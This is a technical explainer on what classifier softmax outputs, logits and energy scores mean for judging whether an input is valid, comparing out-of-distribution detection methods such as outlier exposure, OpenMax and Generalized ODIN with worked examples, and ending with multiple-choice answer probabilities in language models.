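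Liu and colleagues also describe energy as "provably aligned with the density of inputs", meaning that inputs with lower energy are more common in the training distribution. This idea comes from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, who define a joint density of inputs and classes from the logits:

p(x,k) = exp(a_k) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the total of p(x,k) over all inputs and classes equal one. Dividing p(x,k) by its sum over the classes gives the ordinary softmax. That sum, Σ exp(a_k) / Z, is the density of x.

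Latent cognizance treats the sum of exponentials as proportional to P(s|x), while Grathwohl and colleagues treat it as proportional to the density of x among training inputs. Both readings are compatible with every softmax output, because C(x) can be anything, but they can rank inputs in opposite orders. In the table of 1,000 uploads, the blurred shape makes up 20 of the 800 valid photographs and has a validity probability of 0.20. Suppose a sharp photograph of a rare dog breed appears once among the uploads. It is certainly valid, but its frequency among valid photographs is one-twentieth that of the blurred shape.

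Grathwohl and colleagues recognised that ordinary training does not produce a density. They describe the level of the logits as an "extra degree of freedom" that a normal classifier leaves unused, and they added an objective that uses it. Training with this objective raises the log-sum-exp on training images and lowers it on images that the model generates by starting from noise and taking many small random steps towards higher density. Unlike the ordinary training loss, this objective changes when a constant is added to the logits of one image.

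The table compares the AUROC of the resulting density with that of two other scores, all for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The energy column comes from Liu and colleagues.

| Unfamiliar images | Density, network trained for it | Softmax confidence, same network | Energy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

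For the network trained to model density, density was a worse score for detecting unfamiliar images than softmax confidence. It was also worse than the energy score of an ordinary network. If energy worked because it estimated density, we would expect the density score to do better than both. In most of the tests in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021), plain energy-based models, which are also trained to model density, were no better at detection than other ways of estimating density.

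Even the exact density of familiar inputs would not be enough to tell whether an input is valid. Li, Lu and colleagues show why in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, using an example where each input is a single number. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 and 2 respectively. An input at 1 is as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, even though familiar inputs are fairly dense there. Familiar inputs are very rare at −3, but unfamiliar ones are about 3,000 times rarer, so an input there is almost certainly familiar. The best detector ranks larger numbers as more likely to be unfamiliar and has an AUROC of 0.92, while ranking by the exact density of familiar inputs gives 0.86. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred at −2 instead, the best ranking would be reversed, but this change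 could not be detected from the familiar data.

### Why such scores can work anyway

The largest logit, which Vaze and colleagues used in 2022 to recognise inputs from new classes, has no interpretation as a density, yet it usually behaves much like energy. Taking the largest term out of the log-sum-exp shows why:

ln Σ exp(a_i) = a_max + ln(1 + Σ exp(a_i − a_max))

where the sum on the right runs over the other classes. The second term equals minus the logarithm of the confidence. It is 0.41 for logits of 2, 1 and 0, and only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99. Katanyukul and Nakjai use this formula to explain why the largest logit and the exponential score had nearly the same AUROC on hand signs. Neither score is always better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared both with softmax confidence on several image networks, and the order of the three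 changed from one network to another.

One explanation for why these scores can help detect invalid inputs is the size of the network's internal features. The last layer usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, plus a constant. If the constants are zero, doubling every feature doubles every logit.

| Features multiplied by | Logits | Confidence | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 0.909 | 2.09 |
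| 2 | 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 8, −4, −4 | 0.99999 | 8.00 |

Between the last two rows, confidence barely changes while the log-sum-exp doubles. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that the gap between the log-sum-exp used in the energy score and the largest logit only shrinks as the features grow. If a teapot activates the features for ears, fur and legs only weakly, its logits may be small even when one exceeds the others by enough to give a confidence of 0.99. The largest logit and the log-sum-exp would then both be lower than for a typical dog.

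Training may also raise the log-sum-exp on familiar images, although the loss does not require it to be high. Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy lowers the energy of training data by pushing up the logit of the true class. But the push on that logit is exactly as large as the total push downwards on the others. The net effect depends on where the pushes fall. If a small training step could move the logits of one photograph directly, the log-sum-exp would change in proportion to

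y_true − Σ y_i²

where y_true is the output for the true class. With outputs of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for dog, cat and horse, this is +0.155 if the photograph shows a dog, −0.266 if it shows a cat and −0.421 if it shows a horse. If labels occur in the same proportions as the outputs, the average is zero, so a network whose outputs already match the label shares gets no net push.

In practice, though, large networks often classify nearly all their training images correctly. The sum of the squared softmax outputs cannot exceed the largest output, so when the top class is the true one, a training step raises the log-sum-exp or leaves it unchanged. Continued training can therefore raise the log-sum-exp for training images, and for other images to the extent that they share the same features, but the log-sum-exp is still not a probability.

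Because the gradients of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, plain gradient descent also leaves the sum of the last layer's weights over all classes at its starting value. That may be why the sum of the logits detected invalid hand signs so poorly.

### How the level depends on the network

Two networks can have equally good softmax outputs but very different logit levels, so how well the logits indicate whether an input is valid depends on details of training. Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 networks with the same architecture and training photographs. The probability that a given test image was valid was therefore the same for every network, yet the detectors' results varied widely. Some training methods that blend images or regularise strongly squeezed the largest logits into a narrower range, where the values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more.

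Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were also better at recognising new classes. But across Krumpl and colleagues' networks and detectors, the overall correlation between accuracy and detection was only 0.04. The earlier studies compared different architectures, so architecture may partly explain the better detection.

*TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes also receive systematically larger logits than others on familiar data, even when the evidence in a given picture is no stronger. An unfamiliar image that resembles such a class would get too good a score. The paper subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, which removes this difference between classes but would not remove an arbitrary shift for a particular input.

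A ReLU network can also give its highest scores to inputs far from its training data. The cat-and-dog network from the previous section was trained on inputs between −1 and 3, where its log-sum-exp ranges from 1.31 to 4.53. The log-sum-exp is 53 at an input of 100 and 1.31 at −100, the same as at −1. A detector based on energy would therefore accept the input at 100 more readily than any training example, and could not distinguish the input at −100 from one at −1.

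Training can set the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues continued training their networks with an extra penalty on familiar images whose energy was above one chosen value and on unrelated images whose energy was below another. With this penalty, adding a constant to an image's logits changes the loss. The share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 33.0% to 3.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 47.6% for CIFAR-100. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, uses the same penalty but sets the two values from energies measured on the original network. Because these networks were trained on examples of unfamiliar images, their success does not show that an ordinary classifier's logits contain the same information.

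### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues object to any use of a classifier trained only on familiar inputs to detect unfamiliar ones. A network trained to tell cars from trucks must learn features that separate those two classes, but it doesn't need to learn what distinguishes both from a dog. A dog may also share some of the features that the network uses to identify trucks. People can easily see that a dog is neither, so the difficulty comes from what the network was trained to do.

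They demonstrate this with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It was about 95% accurate, but its internal features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A detector that measured distance from the training features separated dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network calculates its logits from these features, so no formula applied to the logits could recover a difference that the features lack.

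Li and colleagues also tested scores based on the outputs and logits. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several trained classes, which makes the network uncertain even though the pictures are familiar. The scores distinguished these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence, entropy, the largest logit and energy each accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks.

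The description of such scores as uncertainty about the trained label is accurate for softmax confidence and entropy but not quite for energy or the largest logit. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 represent the same uncertainty as 12, 11 and 10, but their energies differ by 10. The objection about missing features and the poor results still apply to energy.

Larger networks reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues estimated the best that any detector could do with a network's final features by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the features of a very large Vision Transformer, the classifier's AUROC on images from new ImageNet-like classes was more than five percentage points below perfect. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses those features, which is a little strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear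 one can't. Earlier layers may also retain information that the final features have lost, which could explain why GRAM, the detector that uses many layers, did well in Krumpl and colleagues' tests.

Some poor results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class the network was trained on. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as complementing Li and colleagues' argument, not refuting it, and reports a similar gap on its own tests between ordinary detectors and one trained with unfamiliar examples. *Position* (2026) also addresses the objection, warning that predictive uncertainty mixes ambiguity between known classes with doubt about whether an input belongs to any of them.

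The objection is a convincing reason not to read these scores as probabilities that an input is valid. It is a less convincing reason not to use them, since a score can measure something else and still correlate with whether the input is valid. On CIFAR-10, the energy score's AUROC of about 92% would be enough to catch many invalid inputs with little extra computation.

The strength of that correlation depends on how closely the invalid inputs resemble the trained classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues included energy and the largest logit in their tests on the 655 mislabelled ImageNet images. They also tested eight networks that match images with captions, using scores calculated only from the logits of the 1,000 class names. At thresholds that accepted 95% of valid images, even the best of these scores accepted at least 87.0% of the invalid ones on every network.

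## Estimating validity with an added class or detector

An ordinary classifier is trained only on valid inputs, so it can't learn to estimate P(s|x), the probability that an input is valid. Estimating that probability requires either examples of invalid inputs or an assumption about what they look like.

### A "none of these" class

The most direct design adds one output to the softmax and trains it on invalid examples. Suppose the animal classifier has a fourth class and a training set with the same make-up as the earlier table of 1,000 uploads. For the blurred brown shape, the expected cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs are 0.01 for cat, 0.18 for dog, 0.01 for horse and 0.80 for "none of these". The first three outputs are now values of P(k|x), and one minus the fourth is P(s|x).

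Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) derive the general result in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. At the minimum of the loss, the output for each trained class is P(k|x,s) × P(s|x), and the output for the added class is 1 − P(s|x). The network has learned the product formula from examples. Its softmax still assumes that every input belongs to one of the listed classes, but adding "none of these" to the list makes that assumption true.

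What the added output estimates depends on how people chose the invalid examples. If they picked pictures that show no cat, dog or horse, the output estimates 1 − P(s|x). If they took everything in some other collection, the output estimates the probability that the input came from that collection and not from the training distribution. If that collection includes dogs, training on it pushes the network to reject dogs.

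A separate yes-or-no detector, trained with cross-entropy to tell valid inputs from outliers, can also estimate P(s|x), the probability that an input is valid. A program can then multiply this estimate by the ordinary softmax outputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the detector and the classifier worked better when they shared every layer except the last. With CIFAR-100 as the valid data, sharing layers lowered the average percentage of outliers that the combination accepted from 41.9% to 33.1% across six outlier collections.

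Some researchers generate the invalid examples. Katanyukul and Nakjai describe a method by Neal and colleagues that encodes a training image as a list of numbers, then changes those numbers slightly until the original classifier gives every trained class a low score. A generator turns the result back into an image, which ideally lies just outside the trained classes. Training on such images may give a network tighter class boundaries, but their frequency in training need not match that of real invalid inputs, so the added class's output is hard to interpret as a probability.

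### How common invalid inputs are

P(s|x) depends on the overall share of invalid inputs as well as on the picture. Bayes' rule shows this most simply in terms of odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability:

P(s|x) / P(not s|x) = [P(x|s) / P(x|not s)] × [P(s) / P(not s)]

The fraction in the first brackets is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often valid and invalid inputs look like x. The fraction in the second brackets is the overall odds that an input is valid. The table applies the formula to the simulation by Nakjai and colleagues, at the point (4.5, 6) between the trained classes.

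| | Withheld class is 70% of inputs | Withheld class is 10% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall odds of a valid input | 0.43 | 9 |
| Likelihood ratio at (4.5, 6) | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Odds of a valid input at (4.5, 6) | 0.059 | 1.24 |
| P(s\|x) | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| P(1\|x,s) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| P(1\|x) | 0.04 | 0.44 |

The overall odds and the odds at this point both rise by a factor of 21. The probability of class 1 given a valid input stays at 0.79, because the trained classes keep the same relative frequencies.

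The same arithmetic corrects a detector whose training set had the wrong share of invalid inputs:

new odds at x = old odds at x × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

Suppose the training set had equal numbers of valid and invalid pictures, and the network gives the blurred shape a probability of 0.80 for "none of these". The odds that the shape is valid are then 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If only 5% of inputs are invalid in use, the overall odds that an input is valid rise from 1 to 19, so the odds for this shape become 4.75 and P(s|x) becomes 0.83. The dog probability rises from 0.18 to 0.74. Subtracting ln 19, or 2.94, from the logit of the added class has the same effect. Without the correction, the program would answer "none of these" for a picture that probably shows a dog.

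Weighting outliers in the loss has the same effect as changing their share of the training data. Counting each outlier half as much as each valid example gives the same outputs as training with half as many outliers.

In *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, Alsulaimawi (2026) builds a method on the fact that the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how common the classes are. The method is for problems with two known classes, such as a diagnostic system that moves from a specialist hospital to a general practice where the disease is rarer. Its central assumption is that inputs from each class have the same distribution in both places.

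That premise is much harder to meet for validity, because "invalid" covers many different things. The valid inputs must keep the same mixture of cats, dogs and horses, and the invalid ones the same mixture of teapots, raccoons and empty frames. If the withheld class in the simulation moved to (20, 6) and still made up 70% of the inputs, the validity probability at (4.5, 6) would rise from 0.06 to more than 0.999, but the formula would predict no change. The correction also requires that the old odds were accurate and that somebody knows the new share. Alsulaimawi estimates the new share without labels, from the model's own confident predictions. This estimate could be badly wrong when inputs are invalid, because a new kind of object that the model confidently accepts would count as valid.

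### Separate yes-or-no outputs

*Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers* (Padhy, Nado and colleagues, 2020) replaces the softmax with a separate logistic function for each class. The outputs don't have to sum to one, so a teapot could get low outputs for cat, dog and horse.

Training on valid inputs alone gives no reason to expect this. Of the twenty training photographs that look like the blurred shape, 18 are dogs, so the best answer to "dog or not?" is 0.90. The best answers for cat and horse are 0.05 each, and the three again sum to one. The negative examples for "dog" are all cats and horses, so each output estimates P(k|x,s), just as a softmax output does. The separate outputs of Richard and Lippmann's 1991 network summed to nearly one wherever examples were plentiful. On inputs unlike the training data, separate outputs need not sum to one, but the loss does not determine what values they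 take.

Padhy and colleagues therefore add an assumption in a second version, where each output depends on the distance between the input's internal features and a learned centre for the class:

output = 2 / (1 + exp(distance))

The output is 1 at the centre and 0.09 at a distance of 3. Inputs far from every centre get low outputs for every class. But a teapot whose features fall near the dog centre would still get a high dog output.

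Both versions had a lower calibration error than a softmax on damaged CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, at similar accuracy, and the distance version did best. Padhy and colleagues also mixed CIFAR-100 test images with house numbers or CIFAR-10 images and measured accuracy above each confidence threshold. Separate outputs gave better accuracy than the softmax over a wider range of thresholds. However, the distance version did poorly as a detector because it gave similarly low confidence to unfamiliar images and familiar ones it misclassified. That matters less when a program only has to withhold wrong answers. The distance version was also hard to train from scratch on datasets with as many classes as ImageNet.

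If invalid examples are available, they can serve as negatives for every class. The outputs then estimate P(k|x) and sum to P(s|x). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tried something similar in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, using a CIFAR-10 classifier with separate outputs. Training it to give low outputs on outliers raised its average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 88.8% to 97.1%.

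### Training towards equal probabilities

The main design in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* keeps the ordinary softmax and adds no output. Its loss is

average of −ln y_true on valid examples + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ ln y_k on outliers

The second average is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, 1/K. For images, Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5. They briefly fine-tuned trained classifiers with this loss, using a large collection of small web pictures as outliers for the CIFAR networks. They removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR, but other pictures of cats and dogs could remain. The condition in this design is therefore d, that the input came from the training distribution, rather than s.

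Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the best outputs under this loss are

y_k = P(d|x) × P(k|x,d) + (1 − P(d|x)) / K

where P(d|x) refers to a mixture in which the ratio of outliers to training inputs is λ. This is the two-term formula of Meinke and Hein, with equal class probabilities for outliers.

These outputs combine uncertainty about the class with uncertainty about whether the picture came from the training distribution. If P(d|x) is 0.20 for the blurred shape, the outputs are 0.28, 0.45 and 0.28. A picture that certainly came from the training distribution and had those class probabilities would get the same outputs, so the outputs don't determine P(d|x). The table compares the designs on the blurred shape, assuming that 80% of the training pictures that look like it are invalid in designs that use invalid examples.

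| Design | Cat | Dog | Horse | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, valid examples only | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | no output |
| Yes-or-no outputs, valid examples only | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | no output |
| Softmax with an added class | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Yes-or-no outputs, outliers as negatives | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 | no output |
| Softmax trained towards equal probabilities | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.28 | no output |

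Hendrycks and colleagues also rescale the confidence c so that it can reach zero:

(c − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

For the blurred shape, this rescaling turns 0.447 into 0.17, close to the true dog probability of 0.18. This is because, with the best outputs, the rescaled confidence equals P(d|x) when the class is certain and is otherwise somewhat below the probability of the top class.

Liu and colleagues used an energy penalty on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that at its minimum the softmax outputs are still P(k|x,d), while the log-sum-exp increases linearly with P(d|x). If the two chosen energies are −10 for familiar images and −2 for outliers, the best log-sum-exp is 2 + 8 × P(d|x). Training with outliers therefore ties the level of the logits, which ordinary training leaves undetermined, to P(d|x).

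Meinke and Hein estimate the parts of the two-term formula separately. An ordinary softmax supplies P(k|x,d). Two density models, each a sum of 100 bell curves, describe the training inputs and the outliers, and Bayes' rule combines them:

P(d|x) = p(x|d) / (p(x|d) + λ p(x|not d))

Here λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to training inputs. Meinke and Hein set it to 1 and remark that in principle it should reflect how harmful overconfident predictions are. Choosing λ that way might give a sensible rule for decisions, but the result would no longer be the probability for any actual stream of inputs.

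The advantage of this design is that it provides a guarantee for inputs far from the data. In the table's example, each input is a single number. The training inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the outliers follow one with a standard deviation of 3, both centred at 0. There are three classes, λ = 1, and the softmax always gives one class a probability of 1.

| Input x | Density of training inputs | Density of outliers | P(d\|x) | Final confidence |
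|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.133 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.081 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.000000006 | 0.018 | 0.0000003 | 0.33 |

Meinke and Hein prove that if every outlier curve is wider than every training curve, the final confidence approaches 1/K far from the training data, even for a ReLU network whose softmax confidence approaches 1 there. They also derive an upper limit on the confidence throughout a neighbourhood of an input. When they searched such neighbourhoods around noise images for the most confident prediction, every other method they tested failed on at least one dataset.

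The guarantee comes from the chosen widths of the curves, so it does not depend on which outliers appear. It helps little with a photograph of a wolf, which may lie well inside the region that photographs of dogs occupy. In that region, the result depends on how well a sum of bell curves describes images, and Meinke and Hein acknowledge that other density models are more powerful.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, wanted an output for unknown classes without training on them. Their method, OpenMax, works on a finished classifier:

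1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull curve, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.
3. For a new image, measure the distance to the average of each of the ten top-ranked classes. The class's curve converts this distance into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.
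4. Multiply each of these probabilities by a weight that falls with rank, and move that fraction of the class's logit to a new logit for "unknown".
5. Apply the softmax to all K + 1 logits. Reject the image if "unknown" comes top, or if the largest output is below a threshold.

Suppose a picture has logits of 6 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for horse, so an ordinary softmax gives dog 0.95. Suppose the curves give an outlier probability of 0.9 for both dog and cat. With only three classes, the rank weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so 60% of the dog logit and 30% of the cat logit move to "unknown". The logits become 2.4, 2.1 and 0, with 4.5 for "unknown". The softmax then gives "unknown" 0.82 and dog 0.10.

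The 0.82 shouldn't be read as the probability that the picture is invalid, because it depends on an arbitrary shift in the logits. Subtracting 6 from every logit the network ever produces leaves the ordinary softmax outputs and the Euclidean distances from the class averages unchanged. But OpenMax then starts from logits of 0, −3 and −6, and its output for "unknown" falls to 0.27 for the same picture. The calculation also doesn't include the share of invalid inputs, although Bendale and Boult suggest tuning the settings on a sample of images from other classes. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) calls the output a "pseudo-probability", which seems the right name.

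OpenMax did help to reject invalid images. Bendale and Boult tested AlexNet on 50,000 valid photographs, 15,000 from other classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these images correctly than a threshold on softmax confidence did, and 9,847 more than AlexNet alone. It was good at rejecting fooling images, but Bendale and Boult expected it to miss images from unknown classes that are close variants of known ones. Researchers still use it, for example in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025).

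### Splitting the logit

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, begin with the definition of conditional probability:

P(k|x,d) = P(k,d|x) / P(d|x)

For an unfamiliar picture, both parts of the fraction may be small. If they are 0.09 and 0.10, the softmax output is 0.90. Hsu and colleagues give the network the same shape, by computing each logit as a fraction:

a_k = h_k(x) / g(x)

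In their most robust version, h_k is the cosine similarity between the input's features and a learned direction for class k, and an extra layer outputs g, a number between 0 and 1. They train the network with ordinary cross-entropy on familiar data alone, and hope that h_k will behave like P(k,d|x) and g like P(d|x).

The loss gives little reason to expect h and g to match the two probabilities, because it depends only on the fraction h/g. For example, h = 0.8 with g = 0.1 gives the same loss as h = 0.4 with g = 0.05. Also, g divides a logit and so acts as a temperature that varies with the input, whereas P(d|x) divides a probability. Hsu and colleagues concede that without examples of outliers there is "no principled way" to learn the two probabilities, and they describe the fraction as prior knowledge built into the network.

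The largest h_k nevertheless works well as a score on many benchmarks. With a slight adjustment to each input, it raised the AUROC from 78.1% to 95.9% for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-100 images. A test on DomainNet, a collection of photographs and drawings, shows what kind of difference the score detects. The network learned 173 classes from photographs, and the table gives the AUROC for other inputs.

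| Other inputs | Softmax confidence | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of trained classes | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| Quick drawings of trained classes | 78.8% | 96.9% |

This score flags a quick drawing of a trained class, which is a valid input, far more reliably than it flags a photograph of a new class. It is therefore much better at detecting whether an input came from the training distribution than whether it belongs to a trained class.

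### A softmax with a constant for "no class"

In *How to Generalize Softmax*, a 2025 report from the University of Texas at El Paso, Nguyen, Kreinovich and colleagues ask which formulas could turn K scores into K + 1 probabilities, including one for "no class". They require that the probabilities change continuously with the scores, that the order of the classes makes no difference, and that the probability of no class is always positive. They also require that, if some classes turn out to be impossible, recomputing from the remaining scores gives the same answer as conditional probability.

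Applying consistency to a single class shows that its odds against "no class" depend only on its own score. Every class must use the same function of the score, because order makes no difference. If the formula must also reduce to the ordinary softmax when the object is known to belong to a class, that function has to be a multiple of the exponential. Up to a fixed scaling of the scores, the only possibility is

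P(no class) = C / (C + Σ exp(a_i))

P(class k) = exp(a_k) / (C + Σ exp(a_i))

for some positive constant C.

The proof gives a formula for the odds that an input is valid, Σ exp(a_i) / C, but does not show that the resulting estimates are accurate. The odds depend entirely on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training does not constrain. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and C = 44.4, the probability that the input belongs to no class is 0.80. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax outputs unchanged but lowers that probability to about 0.0002.

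Nguyen and colleagues also derive the formula from Bayes' rule, assuming that the trained classes are equally common and that objects outside them produce every combination of scores equally often. The second assumption is doubtful for real networks, because unfamiliar pictures tend to produce some scores much more often than others. Nguyen and colleagues note that observed frequencies, where available, would give better estimates.

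The constant does no harm if the training set includes invalid examples. A softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a designer can fix the logit of the added class at ln C and let training adjust the other logits relative to it. The formula with the constant is then equivalent to a softmax with an added class.

### Calibration on new kinds of invalid input

Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on a mixture of valid images and outliers from collections not used in training. They counted every prediction on an outlier as wrong. Their main measure resembles expected calibration error, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. All the networks in the table had temperature scaling.

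| Familiar data | No outliers in training | Outliers in training | Outliers in training, rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 22.3% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Training on outliers clearly helped with other kinds of outlier, but the size of the errors depends on the share of invalid images in the test, and the paper is unclear about that share. It describes this test as having equal numbers of valid and invalid images, but its detection experiments use one invalid image for every five valid ones. The smaller share fits the results better, because a ten-class network that is calibrated on valid images would have an average gap of at least 5% if half the images were invalid, and the average gap for house numbers was 2.4%. If the share was one in six, the same networks would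 have larger errors on data with a larger share of invalid inputs.

The test collections also included easy cases such as random noise. The extra training helped very little with outliers close to the trained classes. AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7% for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, and from 61.5% to 63.1% for telling new kinds of scene from familiar ones. Calibration on these close outliers probably improved much less than it did on average.

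Bitterwolf and colleagues' results show how much the kind of outlier matters to an added class. They trained a network with an added class on CIFAR-10, using OpenImages, a large and varied collection, as the outliers. The table gives the share of each collection that a network accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Invalid images | Ordinary softmax confidence | Added class: P(s\|x) | Added class: P(s\|x) × largest P(k\|x,s) |
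|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, held back from training | 63.7% | 0.05% | 1.7% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| Classrooms | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 72.0% | 55.2% |

If a stream had equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and OpenImages images, more than 99.9% of the images that pass the threshold on P(s|x) would be valid. If CIFAR-100 images replaced the OpenImages ones, only 57% would be. The overall share of invalid images is the same in both streams, so the odds formula would leave the validity probabilities unchanged, and they would probably be far too high in the stream with CIFAR-100 images.

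On CIFAR-100, the estimate of P(s|x) was worse than the confidence of an ordinary softmax. Multiplying the estimate by the largest class probability, as in the product formula, worked better than either. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this product when the kind of outlier is unknown, since an image then needs a high score from both the detector and the classifier.

The texture pictures that Roschewitz and colleagues used in 2025 improved calibration on images from new sources, not on images of new classes. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured rejection rather than calibration, but a system that accepts nearly two thirds of the mislabelled ImageNet images is unlikely to have accurate validity probabilities for them.

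### Whether outliers have to represent everything else

Bendale and Boult object that nobody can train on all possible unknown objects. Hsu and colleagues add that the space of possible images is too large to cover, so any selection may bias what the network learns. The failure on CIFAR-100 supports them, since even training on a large and varied set of outliers did not prepare the network for those images.

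But "everything else" has no natural frequencies, so no probability of validity would be right everywhere. If we take the phrase literally and count every combination of pixels as equally likely, almost all outliers are static. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by their density among familiar data is the same as detecting outliers of this kind, and they see this as one reason why density works so poorly as a detector for photographs.

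In a particular deployment, invalid inputs do have frequencies. Raccoons, foxes and blown leaves will appear at the cat flap, and a teapot hardly ever will. The owner could label a few weeks of pictures and train an added class on them. If later visitors resemble those in the sample, the added class estimates the right quantity, and Bitterwolf and colleagues show that no other score would separate valid from invalid inputs better. The 0.05% acceptance rate on held-back OpenImages pictures shows how well this can work, as does the caption-matching network that rejected 94% of Rozumnyi and colleagues' invalid images once it was given the images' correct names.

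The outliers need not include every kind of object either. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on outliers from 10, 30 and 50 CIFAR-100 classes, the area under its precision-recall curve for detecting outliers was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3%, and adding further classes barely changed it. Variety still mattered more than the number of outliers. A CIFAR-100 classifier gained almost nothing from using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers, and networks trained on noisy copies of familiar images only learned to recognise the noise.

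I find the reply convincing for a stable setting such as a cat flap, but less convincing where new kinds of input keep arriving or where a rare one would cause serious harm.

A sample of past inputs cannot contain a kind of object that has not yet appeared, but one can assume a probability for such objects. Katanyukul and Nakjai describe a method by Haines and Xiang in which, after n labelled examples, the next one belongs to a new class with probability α/(α + n). With α = 10 and 990 examples, that is 1%. The formula supplies the missing base rate but doesn't describe what the new objects look like, so Haines and Xiang assume they are distributed like the inputs as a whole.

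## Answer probabilities in language models

A language model's softmax has one output for every token in the vocabulary, including one that marks the end of the text, so whatever comes next is always one of its classes. The model needs no extra class, unlike a classifier of cats, dogs and horses, which needs one for teapots. The validity probability is therefore 1, and P(k|x) equals P(k|x,s). People need the assumption of a valid input again when they use the same outputs to choose between the answers to a question.

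### A probability of what comes next

During pretraining, the input x is a stretch of text and the label is the token that follows it. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output for each token equals the fraction of occurrences of x that are followed by that token. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

Suppose a question about the capital of Australia occurs in 100 training texts, and the next word is "Canberra" in 60 of them, "Sydney" in 30 and something else in 10. A perfectly trained model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.60. This is the probability that a text like these continues with "Canberra", and it would be higher if more of the writers had looked the answer up. It is not the probability that the answer is true, because Canberra is certainly the capital.

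### Renormalising over the letters A to D

Many tests of language models list four options labeled A to D and measure the probability that the model gives each letter as the next token. These four probabilities rarely sum to 1. For example, they might sum to 0.30.

| Next token | Probability | Divided by 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.210 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.015 | 0.05 |
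| Anything else | 0.700 | left out |

Dividing by 0.30 gives the same result as a softmax over the four letters' logits alone. The 0.70 for B is the probability that the reply is B, given that it is one of the four letters. Multiplying 0.70 by 0.30 gives back 0.21, as in the product formula.

The renormalised probabilities don't depend on what the other 0.70 contains. It might belong to replies that begin "The answer is B", in which case leaving it out does little harm, or to replies that begin "None of these".

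Reading 0.70 as the probability that B is correct also assumes that one of the four options is correct. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, call this the "answerability assumption". Questions with no correct option lower accuracy just as invalid images do. If an otherwise calibrated model answers a set of questions with a confidence of 0.70, and 20% of those questions have no correct option, the model is right on 0.70 × 0.80, or 56%, of the set.

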